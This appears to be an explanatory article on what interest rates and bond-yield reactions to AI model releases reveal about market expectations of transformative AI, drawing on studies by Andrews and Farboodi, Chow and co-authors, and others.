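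Policymakers disagree even about the direction of AI's effect on interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr argues that investment and higher expected wages will raise the natural rate, and he has slightly raised his own estimate of it. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will hold inflation down, which would allow lower rates for some time. At a press conference, Warsh spoke of "a race" between AI's efficiency gains and the spending needed to achieve them (Klein 2026).

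### How yields respond to AI news

A more direct test is how bond prices react to news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that real yields fall when new models are released, whereas the theory predicts that they will rise if a release leads investors to expect transformative AI sooner.

The first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI*, covered 15 release events in 2023 and 2024, and US government bond yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, all for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. At some maturities the average decline was more than ten basis points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

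To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, few of the random sets produced a change as extreme as the real one from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it (p = 0.01). With 30 days on either side, the result was weaker (p = 0.08). A second test, which makes fewer assumptions about the timing of releases, gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.21. After correcting for testing many bonds, they got p-values from the first test of 0.039 for the shorter window and 0.132 for the longer one. The short-term fall is therefore fairly well supported, but it is less certain that the fall lasted.

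Yields also fell more when the news about AI was better. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by how forecasts of general AI changed on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters moved the expected date closer, but showed no significant change around the 13 where they moved it further away. The result for good news held when the authors dropped any single release or controlled for economic surprises and stock-market volatility.

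Under the simple model behind the Ramsey rule, the fall implies that investors concluded from new AI models that growth would be slower, that extinction or extreme abundance was less likely, or both. For growth to explain the whole fall, each release would have had to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. The authors find these effects surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

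Bond prices could at least show that changing odds of extinction were not the only cause of their movements. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due on the same date would both be worthless after extinction, so a lower risk of extinction should raise both prices in the same proportion. Instead, the ratio between them changed at longer maturities.

Other economists have proposed mechanisms through which good news about AI could lower yields:

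- Caleb Maresca suggests that AI will enrich people who own shares while the people who set the price of safe bonds gain little or lose income. In the summary of his paper in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero.
- Ricardo Caballero's model supports the hedge-fund trader's objection that gains going mainly to the rich would add to saving and lower rates.
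- Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Lustig, use this to question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

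If Maresca or Caballero is right, low real rates would be compatible with an expectation of transformative AI, which is a serious problem for Chow and his co-authors. However, Maresca's example involves 11% growth, well below their 30% threshold. His mechanism also concerns aligned AI, so it does not show that expecting extinction would lower rates.

The results also depend on which models researchers count. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones, so Björkegren thinks the cumulative effect of AI releases on yields may be smaller. Christensen and Rudebusch likewise found a total decline of only 23 to 35 basis points, far less than the 300 that 30 separate falls of ten basis points would produce, although they used much shorter windows.

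### The authors' later comments

Most of the later public comments come from Halperin. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), a conversation from September, he discusses market efficiency and the gap between AI's strong test results and its limited economic effects. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, he discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

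In another interview, with Justified Posteriors, Halperin put the chance of an AI utopia within a few years at "non-zero" but not high, "as my research would indicate". Halperin also complained that no prediction market offers long-horizon bets on when advanced AI will arrive; the closest one Halperin knew of was on whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. Halperin considers sites such as Metaculus useful but limited, because their forecasters have no money at stake. That criticism also applies to the measure Andrews and Farboodi used to separate good AI news from bad.

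No dated source records a comment by Chow alone on the rise in yields or the studies of AI news, but Chow's name is on the June 2026 version of the joint paper. According to Andrews and Farboodi, its appendix describes several models in which higher growth expectations could leave real yields flat or lower them.
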